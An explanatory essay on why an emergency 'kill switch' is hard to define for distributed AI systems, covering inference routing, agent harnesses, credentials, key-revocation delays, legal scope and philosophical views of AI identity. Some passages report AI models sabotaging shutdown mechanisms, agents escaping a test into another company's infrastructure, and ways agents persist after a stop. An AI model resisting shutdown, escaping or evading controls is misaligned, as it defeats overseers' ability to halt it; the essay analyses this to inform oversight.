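# Why a single emergency shutdown switch is hard to define for distributed AI systems

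## What is running when someone uses an AI product?

An emergency shutdown switch, or kill switch, is a control that halts a machine immediately when something goes wrong. Escalators and factory presses have them. Lawmakers now want the equivalent for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act calls for a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, and a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of such provisions, that the image of a switch hides most of the difficulty.

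Part of the difficulty is physical. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and no single computer could serve them all. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) is right that "there's no single plug to pull." But different companies control many smaller shutoffs, and what each one stops depends on machinery that users never see.

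The core of an AI product is a model, a trained program defined by its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run as many copies of the model as the hardware has room for. Engineers call running a trained model to produce outputs inference. Most leading developers guard their weights, but some publish them for anyone to download (open weights) and cannot recall them afterwards. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how an outside team took a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published and ran it on 12 machines with 96 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing). The team posted instructions so that others could do the same.

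### From the app to the chips and back

When someone types a question into a chat app, the app sends the text and an account identifier to the provider, the company that runs the model and offers it to others. Ordinary server software receives the request. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles this step. An API service (an API lets one program send requests to another) checks that the request is valid and converts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The service then chooses which model should answer and calls the machines that run it, and billing happens afterwards.

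One entry in ChatGPT's model menu can lead to three different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from the GPT-6 rollout, paying users who select GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol at the four lower thinking settings and GPT-6 Astra at the Pro setting. If users on the 200-dollar plan exhaust their weekly Pro allowance, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6.

Some products also have a router, a program that picks which model answers each question. GPT-5 launched with one in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, it chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools the task needed, and explicit wording such as "think hard about this". That December, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest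 Model to Cut Back on Costs*. A provider can therefore remove a router for some customers and keep it for others.

One model can also underlie two products. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described them as the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public and provided Mythos, with safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

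After the software chooses a model, it must find a replica with room for the request. A replica is one running copy of a model on one group of chips, and a popular model has many. A program called a load balancer spreads requests across them. Ojstersek's *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale* (2026), which reports interviews with OpenAI engineers, describes two rounds of balancing. The first is worldwide and depends on geography, free capacity and the type of chip. The second takes place inside the chosen cluster of machines and depends on how busy each replica is, how long the conversation has grown, and whether a replica still holds useful results from earlier in the conversation.

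The replica then produces its answer token by token, and the provider streams it back to the app. Safety classifiers, automated checks that look for forbidden kinds of content, can act on both the request and the answer. On Anthropic's Fable models, they check every request together with everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, and they can cut an answer off midway, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. After most blocks in the consumer apps, the software reruns the request on a model from Anthropic's Opus line, and the conversation stays on that model unless the user switches back. Programs that call the model through the API switch only if their developers have set that up. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions on average triggered the safeguards, but a conversation can start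 on one model and finish on another without the user asking for it.

### How big one replica is

The most advanced models no longer fit on a single machine, and one replica can fill several. Two OpenAI engineers, Fangyuan Li and John Fishbein, told a Google Cloud conference in 2026 that the smallest unit of computing that serves ChatGPT, which they call an engine, runs across several machines in one rack. *Scaling Multi-Node GPU Inference on Google Cloud with Kubernetes*, ZenML's written summary of the talk, describes newer racks of 72 GPUs, four in each of 18 machines, with links that let any GPU exchange data with any other at high speed. OpenAI has written software that lets an engine survive the failure of one machine in its rack.

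These racks stand in Google's datacentres, but the software that assigns work to them runs at OpenAI's main cloud supplier, a different company. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, confirms that some ChatGPT inference runs on such racks at Google Cloud. This already complicates the search for a single switch, because Google runs the building, while OpenAI uses a third firm's computers to control what the chips do.

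Anthropic's arrangement was even more varied. Its September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, lists three chip families (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and three sales channels: the company's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models were too large for a single chip, and each copy took up "tens of chips or more".

DeepSeek's count of its whole fleet is older but unusually exact. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) covers the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, Beijing time. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 226.75 machines with eight GPUs each. At peak they used 278 machines, or about 2,200 GPUs, for the website, app and API together. One group of machines processes the conversation and another generates the answer, and each group has its own load balancers. A single unit of the group that generates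 answers uses 18 machines, or 144 GPUs, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

Division then gives at most fifteen writing units at peak, and the true number must have been lower because some of the 278 machines did the reading. One large public service may therefore consist of a dozen or so enormous units, while another may have thousands of small ones. DeepSeek's design also makes it harder to say what counts as one replica, because reading and writing happen on separate machines. OpenAI's setup raises the same difficulty for a different reason. Ojstersek reports that a smaller model runs alongside the main one and proposes several tokens at a time, which the main model accepts or rejects.

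### Where the memory of a conversation sits

A session is one continuing conversation or task. Its requests arrive one after another and can go to different replicas. All replicas of a model run from the same weights, and answering a question does not change those weights, so a conversation has no lasting effect on any replica. The model's answers fit the conversation because the software sends it the earlier text along with each new question. Yu and Nathan write that, until OpenAI reworked its API, every follow-up request from the company's coding agent, Codex, included the full history, and the servers processed all of it again.

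Before a model writes the first token of an answer, it has to process everything said so far. Repeating that work for every request is wasteful, and avoiding the waste explains most of how routing works. A replica can cache the intermediate results, so if the next request from the same session goes to the same replica, only the new text needs processing. *DLB* (2026), a paper on a load balancer for large inference services, estimates that 60% to 70% of requests can benefit from this reuse, and that it cuts the work of processing the input by 40% to 50%.

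Load balancers therefore try to return a session to the replica that served it last, which engineers call sticky routing, but this is only a preference. The balancer in *DLB* sends a session back to the same group of servers as long as that is likely to be faster, counting the saved work, and otherwise moves it. *GORGO* (2026) combines cached work, current load and network distance into a single measure for routing among replicas in several regions of the world. *CacheRoute* (2026) found that planned routing on 60 GPUs achieved 2.3 times the capacity of the best rival method, in a workload where 80.8% of requests belonged to conversations with several turns. It also found that tying sessions to replicas can reduce capacity when there is little to reuse, which gives a provider a reason to let sessions move between replicas.

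The balancer has more chances to move an agent session than a chat session. In 445 coding sessions that *Talaria* (2026) examined, the median session made 11 calls to the model, and one in twenty made about 49 or more. The balancer can send any of those calls to a different replica if the previous one is busy or gone.

Very little would be lost with the old replica, because the lasting record is the text, which is usually stored in a database behind the app or in the files of the program that started the session. Some providers also hold recent turns in a server's working memory while a connection stays open. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* notes that this need not involve permanent storage. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode*, a request can return an error when the server no longer has the earlier turn in memory, and the calling program must then send the conversation again. Losing the cached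 calculations matters even less, since any replica can redo them from the text after a delay. DeepSeek kept its cache on disk, and 56.3% of the tokens its models read on the day of the count came from there.

Sticky routing can make a fault worse for some users and harder to diagnose. On 5 August 2025 a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for longer conversations. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Because follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, some users had persistent problems while others noticed nothing, and Anthropic says the contradictory reports slowed its diagnosis.

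Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platforms and Google's on 16 September. The rollout on Amazon Bedrock was still under way when the postmortem appeared. Engineers deliberately roll out ordinary fixes gradually, so an emergency order would presumably take effect much faster, but it would still have to go through the same three channels.

### What turns a model into an agent

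An agent is a model together with a program that lets it take actions towards a goal over many steps. The program, which engineers often call a "harness", is ordinary software. It sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, which are operations the program can carry out, such as searching files or calling a website. The model's output names a tool and the inputs for it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task is done or something interrupts the loop. Yu and Nathan explain that the loop makes dozens of requests when Codex fixes a bug. The model runs on OpenAI's side, while the tools that search, edit and test the code run on the user's computer.

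Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) shows that the parts of an AI agent can run separately. Anthropic first put the agent program, the session log and the sandbox (where the model's code runs) in a single container, a sealed-off environment on one server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then separated the parts. The log is now stored outside the agent program, so if the program crashes, a new copy can start on another machine, fetch the log and resume from the last entry. If the sandbox fails, the program reports an error to the model, and a new sandbox can replace the old one.

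This design was meant to improve reliability, but it also means that the agent no longer depends on any particular running program. Its log persists, and any new copy of the program with access to the log can carry on from it. Many agents are simpler and still run on one server, so whether a crash ends an agent depends on a design choice that an outsider cannot see.

The other new part is the credential, a password or digital key that lets a program use an account or service. Without one, an agent can do little in the outside world. In Anthropic's first design, the credentials were in the same container as the code that the model wrote. An attacker who tricked the model into reading them could have started new sessions and assigned work to those sessions. In the later design, a separate store holds the keys for outside services, and an intermediate program fetches the right key and makes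 the call, so the agent program never receives it. Someone who wants to cut such an agent off from a service has to go to that store or to the company that issued the key.

These parts rarely all belong to one company. Perez notes that the agent program and the model usually run on different companies' servers, and that some deployments involve more than two companies.

### An agent that pays invoices

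In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers, which makes the firm the agent's deployer. The agent program runs on a server the firm rents from a cloud company, whose software restarts the program after a crash. The program calls a provider's model and holds credentials for the provider, an online accounting service and the firm's bank.

An invoice for 1,800 euros arrives by email. The program sends its text to the model, which outputs a request for the matching purchase order. The program looks that up in the accounting service and returns the result to the model, quite possibly to a different replica. The model then outputs an instruction to pay 1,800 euros on Friday. The program passes the instruction to the bank, which accepts it and returns a reference number, and the program logs the number. A third call to the model produces a short note for the firm's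 bookkeeper.

The model produced text without connecting to the bank itself. The firm's program then used the firm's key to send the bank a payment order based on that text, and the order stays in the bank's computers until Friday.

| Part | What it does | Who runs or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Calls the model, runs the tools, writes the log | The firm, on a server it rents from the cloud company |
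| Session log | Records each step, so that a restarted program can continue | The firm, in a database at the cloud company |
| Model | Produces the next step as text | The provider, perhaps on another company's chips |
| Credentials | Open the accounts at the provider, the accounting service and the bank | The firm holds them; each issuer can cancel its own |
| Accounting service | Holds the purchase orders | A software company |
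| Bank account | Holds the money and carries out payments | The bank |

### One replica out of 2,000

Now give the provider a size, also invented. It runs 2,000 replicas of the model, spread equally over five sites, and 400,000 sessions are open. Each site has 400 replicas and 80,000 sessions. Each replica carries 400,000 ÷ 2,000 = 200 sessions, and one of them belongs to the invoice-paying agent. (A session needs no computing while a person is reading or a tool is running, so far fewer than 200 are active at any moment.)

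When an engineer switches that replica off, the load balancer directs its 200 sessions to other replicas. This automatic transfer of work from failed machines to working ones is called failover. Even if all 200 sessions stay at the same site, 399 replicas share them, and the average load there rises from 200 sessions to about 200.5, an increase of a quarter of one percent. Half-finished answers break off, and the programs waiting for them resend their requests. The replica that picks up the invoice session has no cached work from it, so it has to read the conversation from the beginning, which takes a little longer than usual. The agent then pays the invoice, and any other agents among the 200 sessions also keep running.

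Providers design these products to stay available. Steve Coffey, who works on the API behind Codex, told Ojstersek that OpenAI aims for 99.99% availability and prioritizes it over speed because a slow answer is better than none.

The calculation assumes spare capacity elsewhere, and losing a whole site would require much more of it. It also assumes many small replicas, which makes the loss of one easier to absorb. DeepSeek's service in early 2025 had at most fifteen very large units. With fifteen, losing one would put about 7% more work on each of the other fourteen. If those were already close to full, users would notice slower answers and some requests might fail, but the agent program could keep retrying until a request succeeded.

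## What counts as the system to be stopped?

An emergency stop button works because the engineers who fitted it decided in advance what it would stop. Two international standards set out how such buttons should behave. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops for machinery, and IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines. Under ISO 13850, which Perez quotes, a "single human action" starts the stop, which "shall override all other functions".

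IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, which suits a heavy rotor that would otherwise keep coasting. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on, so it does not qualify as an emergency stop. AI agents have rough equivalents. Killing the agent program in the middle of a task resembles category 0. Letting it finish the current bank transaction and log the result before it closes resembles category 1. Pausing the program while its credentials stay valid resembles category 2, because the agent can act again as soon as someone unpauses it.

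These rules depend on four assumptions: the machine is a single object with a known boundary, people nearby can see the danger, one person's action is enough, and the machine is safer stopped than running. Perez compares stops in four settings (escalators, process plants, railways and agentic AI), and fewer of the assumptions hold as the settings get harder.

### From the escalator to the AI agent

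An escalator fits all four assumptions, but its stop button can still go unused. On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The button was marked and within reach. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the button, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

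Abruptly stopping a chemical plant can cause the very release that the operators were trying to prevent, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order until it reaches a defined safe state. The danger can also be hard to see. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the control room misread several alarms, and a gas release killed four workers.

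On a railway, the system to be stopped has no clear boundary, because trains share track and halting one changes what the trains behind it can safely do. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, if a train stopped on the line, the guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. Stopping a train can also depend on more than one person. On current trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations sends a message to the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm in a smoky carriage and saw no response. About thirteen, including children, climbed out onto the track.

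The closest railway case to the boundary problem is the July 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. A crew had parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope for the night, held by a combination of hand brakes and air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. This made the locomotive safe, but the whole train had to be kept still, and no other locomotive was running to keep up the air pressure. The air brakes slowly released, and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

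According to Perez, none of the four assumptions holds for agentic AI. The activity can be interrupted at several sites, but halting it at one does not halt it at the others. The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only a part of it. The regulated firm largely judges for itself whether there is a danger, and effects that the agent has already produced elsewhere remain after it is stopped.

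A single shutdown switch is easier to define for simple deployments. If an agent runs as one program on one server, its owner can stop it with one command, much as pressing a button stops an escalator. The command does not stop anything the agent has already sent to other people's computers.

Perez adds that an AI system, unlike an escalator or a train, may work against its own stop. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a benchmark built from realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%. Nobody knows the rate in real deployments. Resistance is a separate problem from distribution, though, because even a perfectly obedient agent can have parts at five companies.

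### Seven things a stop order could name

Perez uses "system" for the whole assembly and separates the model from the program only where the difference affects the shutdown. That works for a legal study, but anyone ordering a shutdown must specify what to shut down. At least seven things could be the target, and each has its own test of sameness, meaning what must persist for it to count as the same thing. Ordinary maintenance makes these tests harder to apply, because providers update models, fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of examples), change routers and restart programs from saved records.

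| Candidate | What makes it the same one | After a model update or fine-tune | After a change of router | After a restart from saved records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same file of numbers | Different | Same, though fewer requests may reach it | Same |
| Replica | The same running copy on the same chips | Different, once it loads the new file | Same | Different, but equally useful |
| Session | One continuing record of text | Same, with another model answering | Same | Same |
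| Agent | The same task, log and credentials | Same | Same | Same, even on another server |
| Group of agents | A shared task or channel of communication | Same | Same | Same, if the members regain that task or channel |
| Product | The service that customers know by one name | Same | Same | Same |
| Chain of firms | The companies on whose services the activity depends | Same, unless a supplier changes | Different, if work goes to another firm | Same, unless the restart moves it to another firm |

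Of the things a shutdown order could name, engineers can identify weights and replicas most exactly, but routine maintenance replaces them. An order that names a particular file can therefore lapse at the next update. Naming the product instead makes the order last much longer, but leaves it unclear which machines have to stop.

Whether a shutdown order covers fine-tuned versions of a model depends on the test for what counts as the same model. A strict test compares the files number by number, so an order against the original would not cover a version with even slight further training. A loose test counts everything derived from the original, which could include thousands of harmless variants made by customers.

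Neither test suits every case. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, pushed models into a broadly "evil" persona that carried over into unrelated contexts. If someone released a variant like that, the shutdown order should cover the variant but could leave its parent running. If the flaw came from the original training, the order might have to cover the parent and all its descendants.

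Product names also don't correspond one-to-one with models. Someone who selects GPT-6 in ChatGPT may reach any of three models, as described earlier, so an order to stop "GPT-6" could mean the menu entry or any of the models behind it. Conversely, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were one model sold as two products.

Restarts can also duplicate an agent, because saved records can be restored more than once. Suppose the firm with the invoice-paying agent restores a backup of its log on a second server, not realising that the first is still running. Both programs now have the same task, log and bank credentials, so both pass the test for being the agent. If someone shuts down "the agent" on one server, the other can still pay the next invoice.

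### How philosophers count AI systems

Some philosophers ask the same question because they want to know whether anything in an AI product has beliefs or deserves moral consideration. To find out, they need to know what the candidates are and how many exist. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University and a guest on the podcast *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?*, says the early picture of AI as a single, self-contained system no longer holds. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that users talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads", not to abstract models or pieces of hardware.

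Beckmann and Butlin explain that Chalmers reaches his answer by elimination. Whatever people talk to should really process the inputs and produce the outputs. It should also last through the conversation, form a single system, and have coherent apparent beliefs and desires that match the ones people attribute to it. Chalmers rejects the model because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one context to another. He rejects hardware because successive steps of a conversation can run in New York, Texas and California, while one chip can serve many conversations at once. He also rejects the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens, because a router can change the model midway and he thinks the user is still talking to the same thing.

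The remaining candidate is the thread, a series of running copies in which each passes the conversation's history to the next. Congdon (2025) quotes this definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* and accepts much of it, but doubts that threads have much substance. Software could in principle switch between two companies' models at every token, and Congdon would expect the answers to remain coherent. On that view, continuity exists at most from one token to the next, and readers supply any longer continuity themselves.

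The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections inside the model are far richer. Each time a model predicts a token, it draws on the cached results for earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. They conclude that the best of the established candidates is the model as it runs in one conversation, even if a conversation that changes models then contains more than one mind.

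None of this helps an operator decide what to switch off. The connections may matter a great deal to whether a mind persists, but deleting the cache that carries them only delays the next answer.

Some philosophers identify the individual with a character, or persona, that a model can adopt. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character can have a continuous psychology even when several models produce its behaviour, provided that attributing beliefs and desires to the character predicts what it will do. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes being alike from being the same individual, so two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern. The same distinction matters for a stop order, because switching off one of two identical agents leaves the other running.

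Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* takes its name from a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. Someone can fell a trunk without affecting the others, so the trunk and the grove are individuals in different senses. For AI, the essay considers whether the individual could be a conversation, a model, a family of successive models, a character, or even all current AI systems together.

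Kulveit asks whether a cutting of Pando planted somewhere else would still be Pando. A copy of open weights on a stranger's computer is like that cutting, and nothing done to the developer's own copies will affect it. Kulveit also suggests that, with enough data, someone could fine-tune a different model to reproduce a character fairly well. Withdrawing a model might then leave its character in use on another company's weights.

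Lawyers need to count AI systems as well. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a scenario involving copies of Claude, agents built on another company's model, Amazon's Alexa and an AI-powered mapping service, and asks how many AI actors it contains. One of its answers is a "thin" identity that connects each AI's actions to a human principal (the person or organisation it acts for). This is more useful in an emergency than a theory of mind, because people can use it to find out whom to call. But that person may control only the account, while the model and the half-finished transaction are at other companies.

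On most of these philosophical views, users are not talking to a particular machine. This fits the engineering, because turning off a replica does not end the sessions it was serving. Philosophers may never agree on what users are talking to instead. *The Artificial Self* finds many coherent ways to draw the boundary, and Beckmann and Butlin accept that no single answer may prove clearly correct. They cite Jones and colleagues, who argue that the right count can vary with the context. These theories are also about things that think, or seem to, while a stop order is about things that act. For example, a payment order waiting in a bank's computer may be the only thing that needs stopping, even though it has no beliefs.

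### Fitting the boundary to the harm

If how we count systems can vary with the context, the context that matters in an emergency is the harm. We can test this on the hypothetical provider from the previous section, which has 2,000 replicas at five sites and 400,000 open sessions.

Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice-paying agent false bank details, and the agent orders a payment of 1,800 euros for Friday. The bookkeeper notices on Wednesday. Cancelling the order at the bank stops the payment, and replacing the agent's bank credential prevents another while someone investigates. Withdrawing the model would interrupt the other 399,999 sessions without stopping Friday's payment.

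Now suppose that faulty equipment at one of the five sites corrupts the answers. Stopping any particular agent would not help, because the fault affects whichever sessions are running there. The system to be stopped is the site's 400 replicas. Withdrawing the weights everywhere would also shut down the 1,600 healthy replicas at the other sites.

If someone publishes a phrase that bypasses the model's safeguards in any session, the provider has to change the safeguards or withdraw the model at every site and through every company that sells access. Closing the accounts of the first people to use the phrase would not be enough, because others would copy them.

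Harm can also be too spread out to show up in any one place. Perez describes a widely used assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies a stop. Someone watching one session might never see the problem, and the system to stop is the whole deployment.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes several routes to catastrophe, including human misuse, which can begin with a system that works exactly as intended. In that case, the obvious thing to stop is the user's access.

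A switch that withdraws the model would suit the safeguard failure, but it would shut down far more than the faulty site and would not stop the fraudulent payment. A switch that cancels the agent's bank credential would prevent the next payment but do nothing about the other problems. Switches fixed in advance can still be useful. A firm whose agent pays invoices can guess that a wrong payment is its most likely emergency and arrange a quick way to reach the bank, much as an escalator's designers can guess that someone will get caught in the steps. A single switch for every emergency is difficult to define because its designers would have to guess the harm as well.

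Regulators in other fields have matched the scope of their response to the harm, as Perez's cases show. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they grounded every 737 MAX because the suspected fault lay in the design. After a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the permits of one company, Cruise. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, Tesla sent out a software update while the cars stayed on the road.

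### Stopping everything the developer runs

A regulator might answer that, in an emergency, it should order the developer to stop everything it runs and leave such distinctions for later. This has the advantage that the regulator needs to contact only one company and nobody has to find the faulty agent first.

Aviation partly supports drawing a broad boundary when the cause of a failure is unknown. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It chose a broad boundary because it did not yet know enough to draw a narrow one. The order still allowed aircraft already in the air to complete their "soonest planned landing", so it included a safe way to end flights in progress.

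The proposal works best for a model that exists only on the developer's own machines, such as one being tested before release. Even then, someone has to know whose model it is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Until then, an outside regulator could not have clearly identified the developer.

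After a model is released, the word "runs" becomes ambiguous. Some copies of OpenAI's models are in Google's datacentres, and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its own platform. Whether the developer runs those copies is arguable. The developer clearly does not run copies of open weights that other people have downloaded.

Shutting down "everything", taken literally, would include the safety classifiers and the logs that investigators would need to find out what had happened. It would also cut off hundreds of millions of people to deal with a fault that might affect very few of them.

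Courts have objected to stops this broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order, faulting the government for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government replaced the order with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this was not contempt. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies eventually went bankrupt.

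Even if the developer shuts its model down completely, the agent can keep running. The invoice-paying program, its log and its bank credentials are outside the developer's control. If the firm has set the program to call a second provider when the first is unavailable, it will send the saved text to another company's model and continue paying invoices.

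## What happens when an app or account is cut off?

The narrowest ways to stop an AI system leave the model running for everyone else. A company can end one request or session, switch off one feature of its app, revoke one key, ban one account, or block one pattern of use across many accounts. Each works by refusing the next request, but they differ in how soon the refusal takes effect and how easily the person or program sending the requests can get around it.

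### Ending a request or session

Many companies route their agents' traffic through a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and the services they use and can block requests. MintMCP sells a gateway with one switch for a whole organisation. When an administrator flips it, open sessions fail at their next request. The administrator can still log in and reverse it. The switch affects only that organisation, but it also blocks employees who use the same gateway.

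PolicyLayer, which sells a similar product, checks its rules before every tool call, so a new rule that denies everything applies from the next call. The rule cannot stop calls that the gateway has already forwarded, such as a payment order that the invoice-paying agent has sent to the bank.

A badly timed cutoff can make things worse. Suppose the bank accepts the payment order but someone ends the session before the program logs the reference number. A restarted agent could find no payment in its log and pay the supplier again. TechTarget suggests rollback mechanisms that return files or a database to an earlier state after a stop. Rollback helps with a company's own records but cannot recall a sent email.

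### Switching off a feature

Apps often have feature flags, settings that the software reads before it does something optional, such as calling a model. If an online shop has an AI assistant that issues refunds, the shop could use a flag to turn the assistant off while customers keep shopping. The change takes time to reach every server, because each server uses a local copy of the setting and checks for updates only at intervals.

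Pan, in *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, traces the typical path of a shutoff setting. Saving the change takes about 0.2 seconds, and copying it to other regions takes 1 to 3 seconds. A network that stores copies close to the servers may hold the old setting for another 30 to 60 seconds. Each server may then wait up to 60 seconds before checking again, and a web page with its own timer can add 30 to 60 more. The total can reach about three minutes, during which an agent making 50 paid calls a second at five cents each would spend about $450.

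These are one engineer's typical figures, and a real product could be faster or slower. A company can cut the delay to a few seconds or less by sending the change straight to each server's memory. Pan recommends timing the switch every three months, because routine work such as adding another cache can slow it down without anyone noticing.

### Revoking a key

A program usually sends its key with each request, so when the owner revokes the key, the issuer has to update every server that checks keys. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured how long this took at Google. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until the servers had accepted none for several minutes.

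The deleted keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, Google's servers accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. An agent program that resends failed requests could therefore have kept running for much of the time before its key stopped working.

Google told users on the deletion screen that the key could no longer be used. The company closed Leon's report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now. Google could already revoke other credentials much faster. A newer type of key for its Gemini models stopped working in about a minute, and keys for service accounts, which belong to programs, stopped in about five seconds.

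Many services add a different delay because they check an account once and then issue an access token, a temporary pass that other servers accept until it expires. Deleting the account does not by itself cancel the pass. On Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, a pass generally lasts an hour, and without a faster mechanism the service might keep accepting a deleted account's pass for that long.

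Microsoft's faster mechanism notifies services when someone disables an account. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. Because Microsoft now relies on these notices in emergencies, it lets passes last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). If a notice failed to arrive, a pass could in principle keep working for more than a day after the account was disabled.

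Customers who reach a model through a cloud company have to follow that company's procedure to cut off access. Short-term keys for Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting access to models, can last up to 12 hours, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces API keys for streamlined development* (2025). AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* explains that customers can deactivate, reset or delete a long-term key. To cut off a short-term key before it expires, they change the permissions behind it.

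Products marketed as kill switches for agents can have the same gap. Okta, which manages logins for businesses, uses the term for a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and the server that issues its passes. The agent then cannot get new passes, but any it already holds stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too.

### Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch

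MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects businesses' computer systems, offers a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to MuleSoft, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. A soft stop lets current work finish, much like a category 1 stop on a machine, while a hard stop cuts the agent's traffic immediately. The company says the switch revokes the agent's access tokens and blocks its credentials, so the stop "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it."

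That is the vendor's claim. MuleSoft's announcements and manual cite no independent test, and Axios likewise attributes the claim to the company.

MuleSoft's manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a quarantine feature that works only on gateways that customers run themselves. It blocks an agent's access to a model proxy, a gateway between agents and a model, and an administrator has to install the switch on each proxy separately. A quarantine can therefore close only the proxies where someone has installed the switch, although MuleSoft advertises that it closes every proxy at once.

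The switch recognises an agent only if its identifier exactly matches the one on the block list, so the customer must already have given each agent its own identity. An agent with its own key to a model provider could also bypass the proxy. MuleSoft's remedy is to hold keys in a separate store, like the one Anthropic built for its agents, which works as long as nobody has given the agent another key.

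The product looks most useful for reversing a shutdown. MuleSoft promises that one Restore command returns an agent to its previous state, so a false alarm causes seconds of downtime and operators have less reason to hesitate to stop an agent. It also advises customers to practice stopping and restoring an agent that isn't doing real work.

### Banning an account

Revoking a key stops one program, while banning an account is meant to keep out the person or organisation behind it. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

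One group, apparently based in Russia, ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. It used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI already blocked access from Russia, but the group got around this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The other group, apparently in Iran, also used VPNs. It invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

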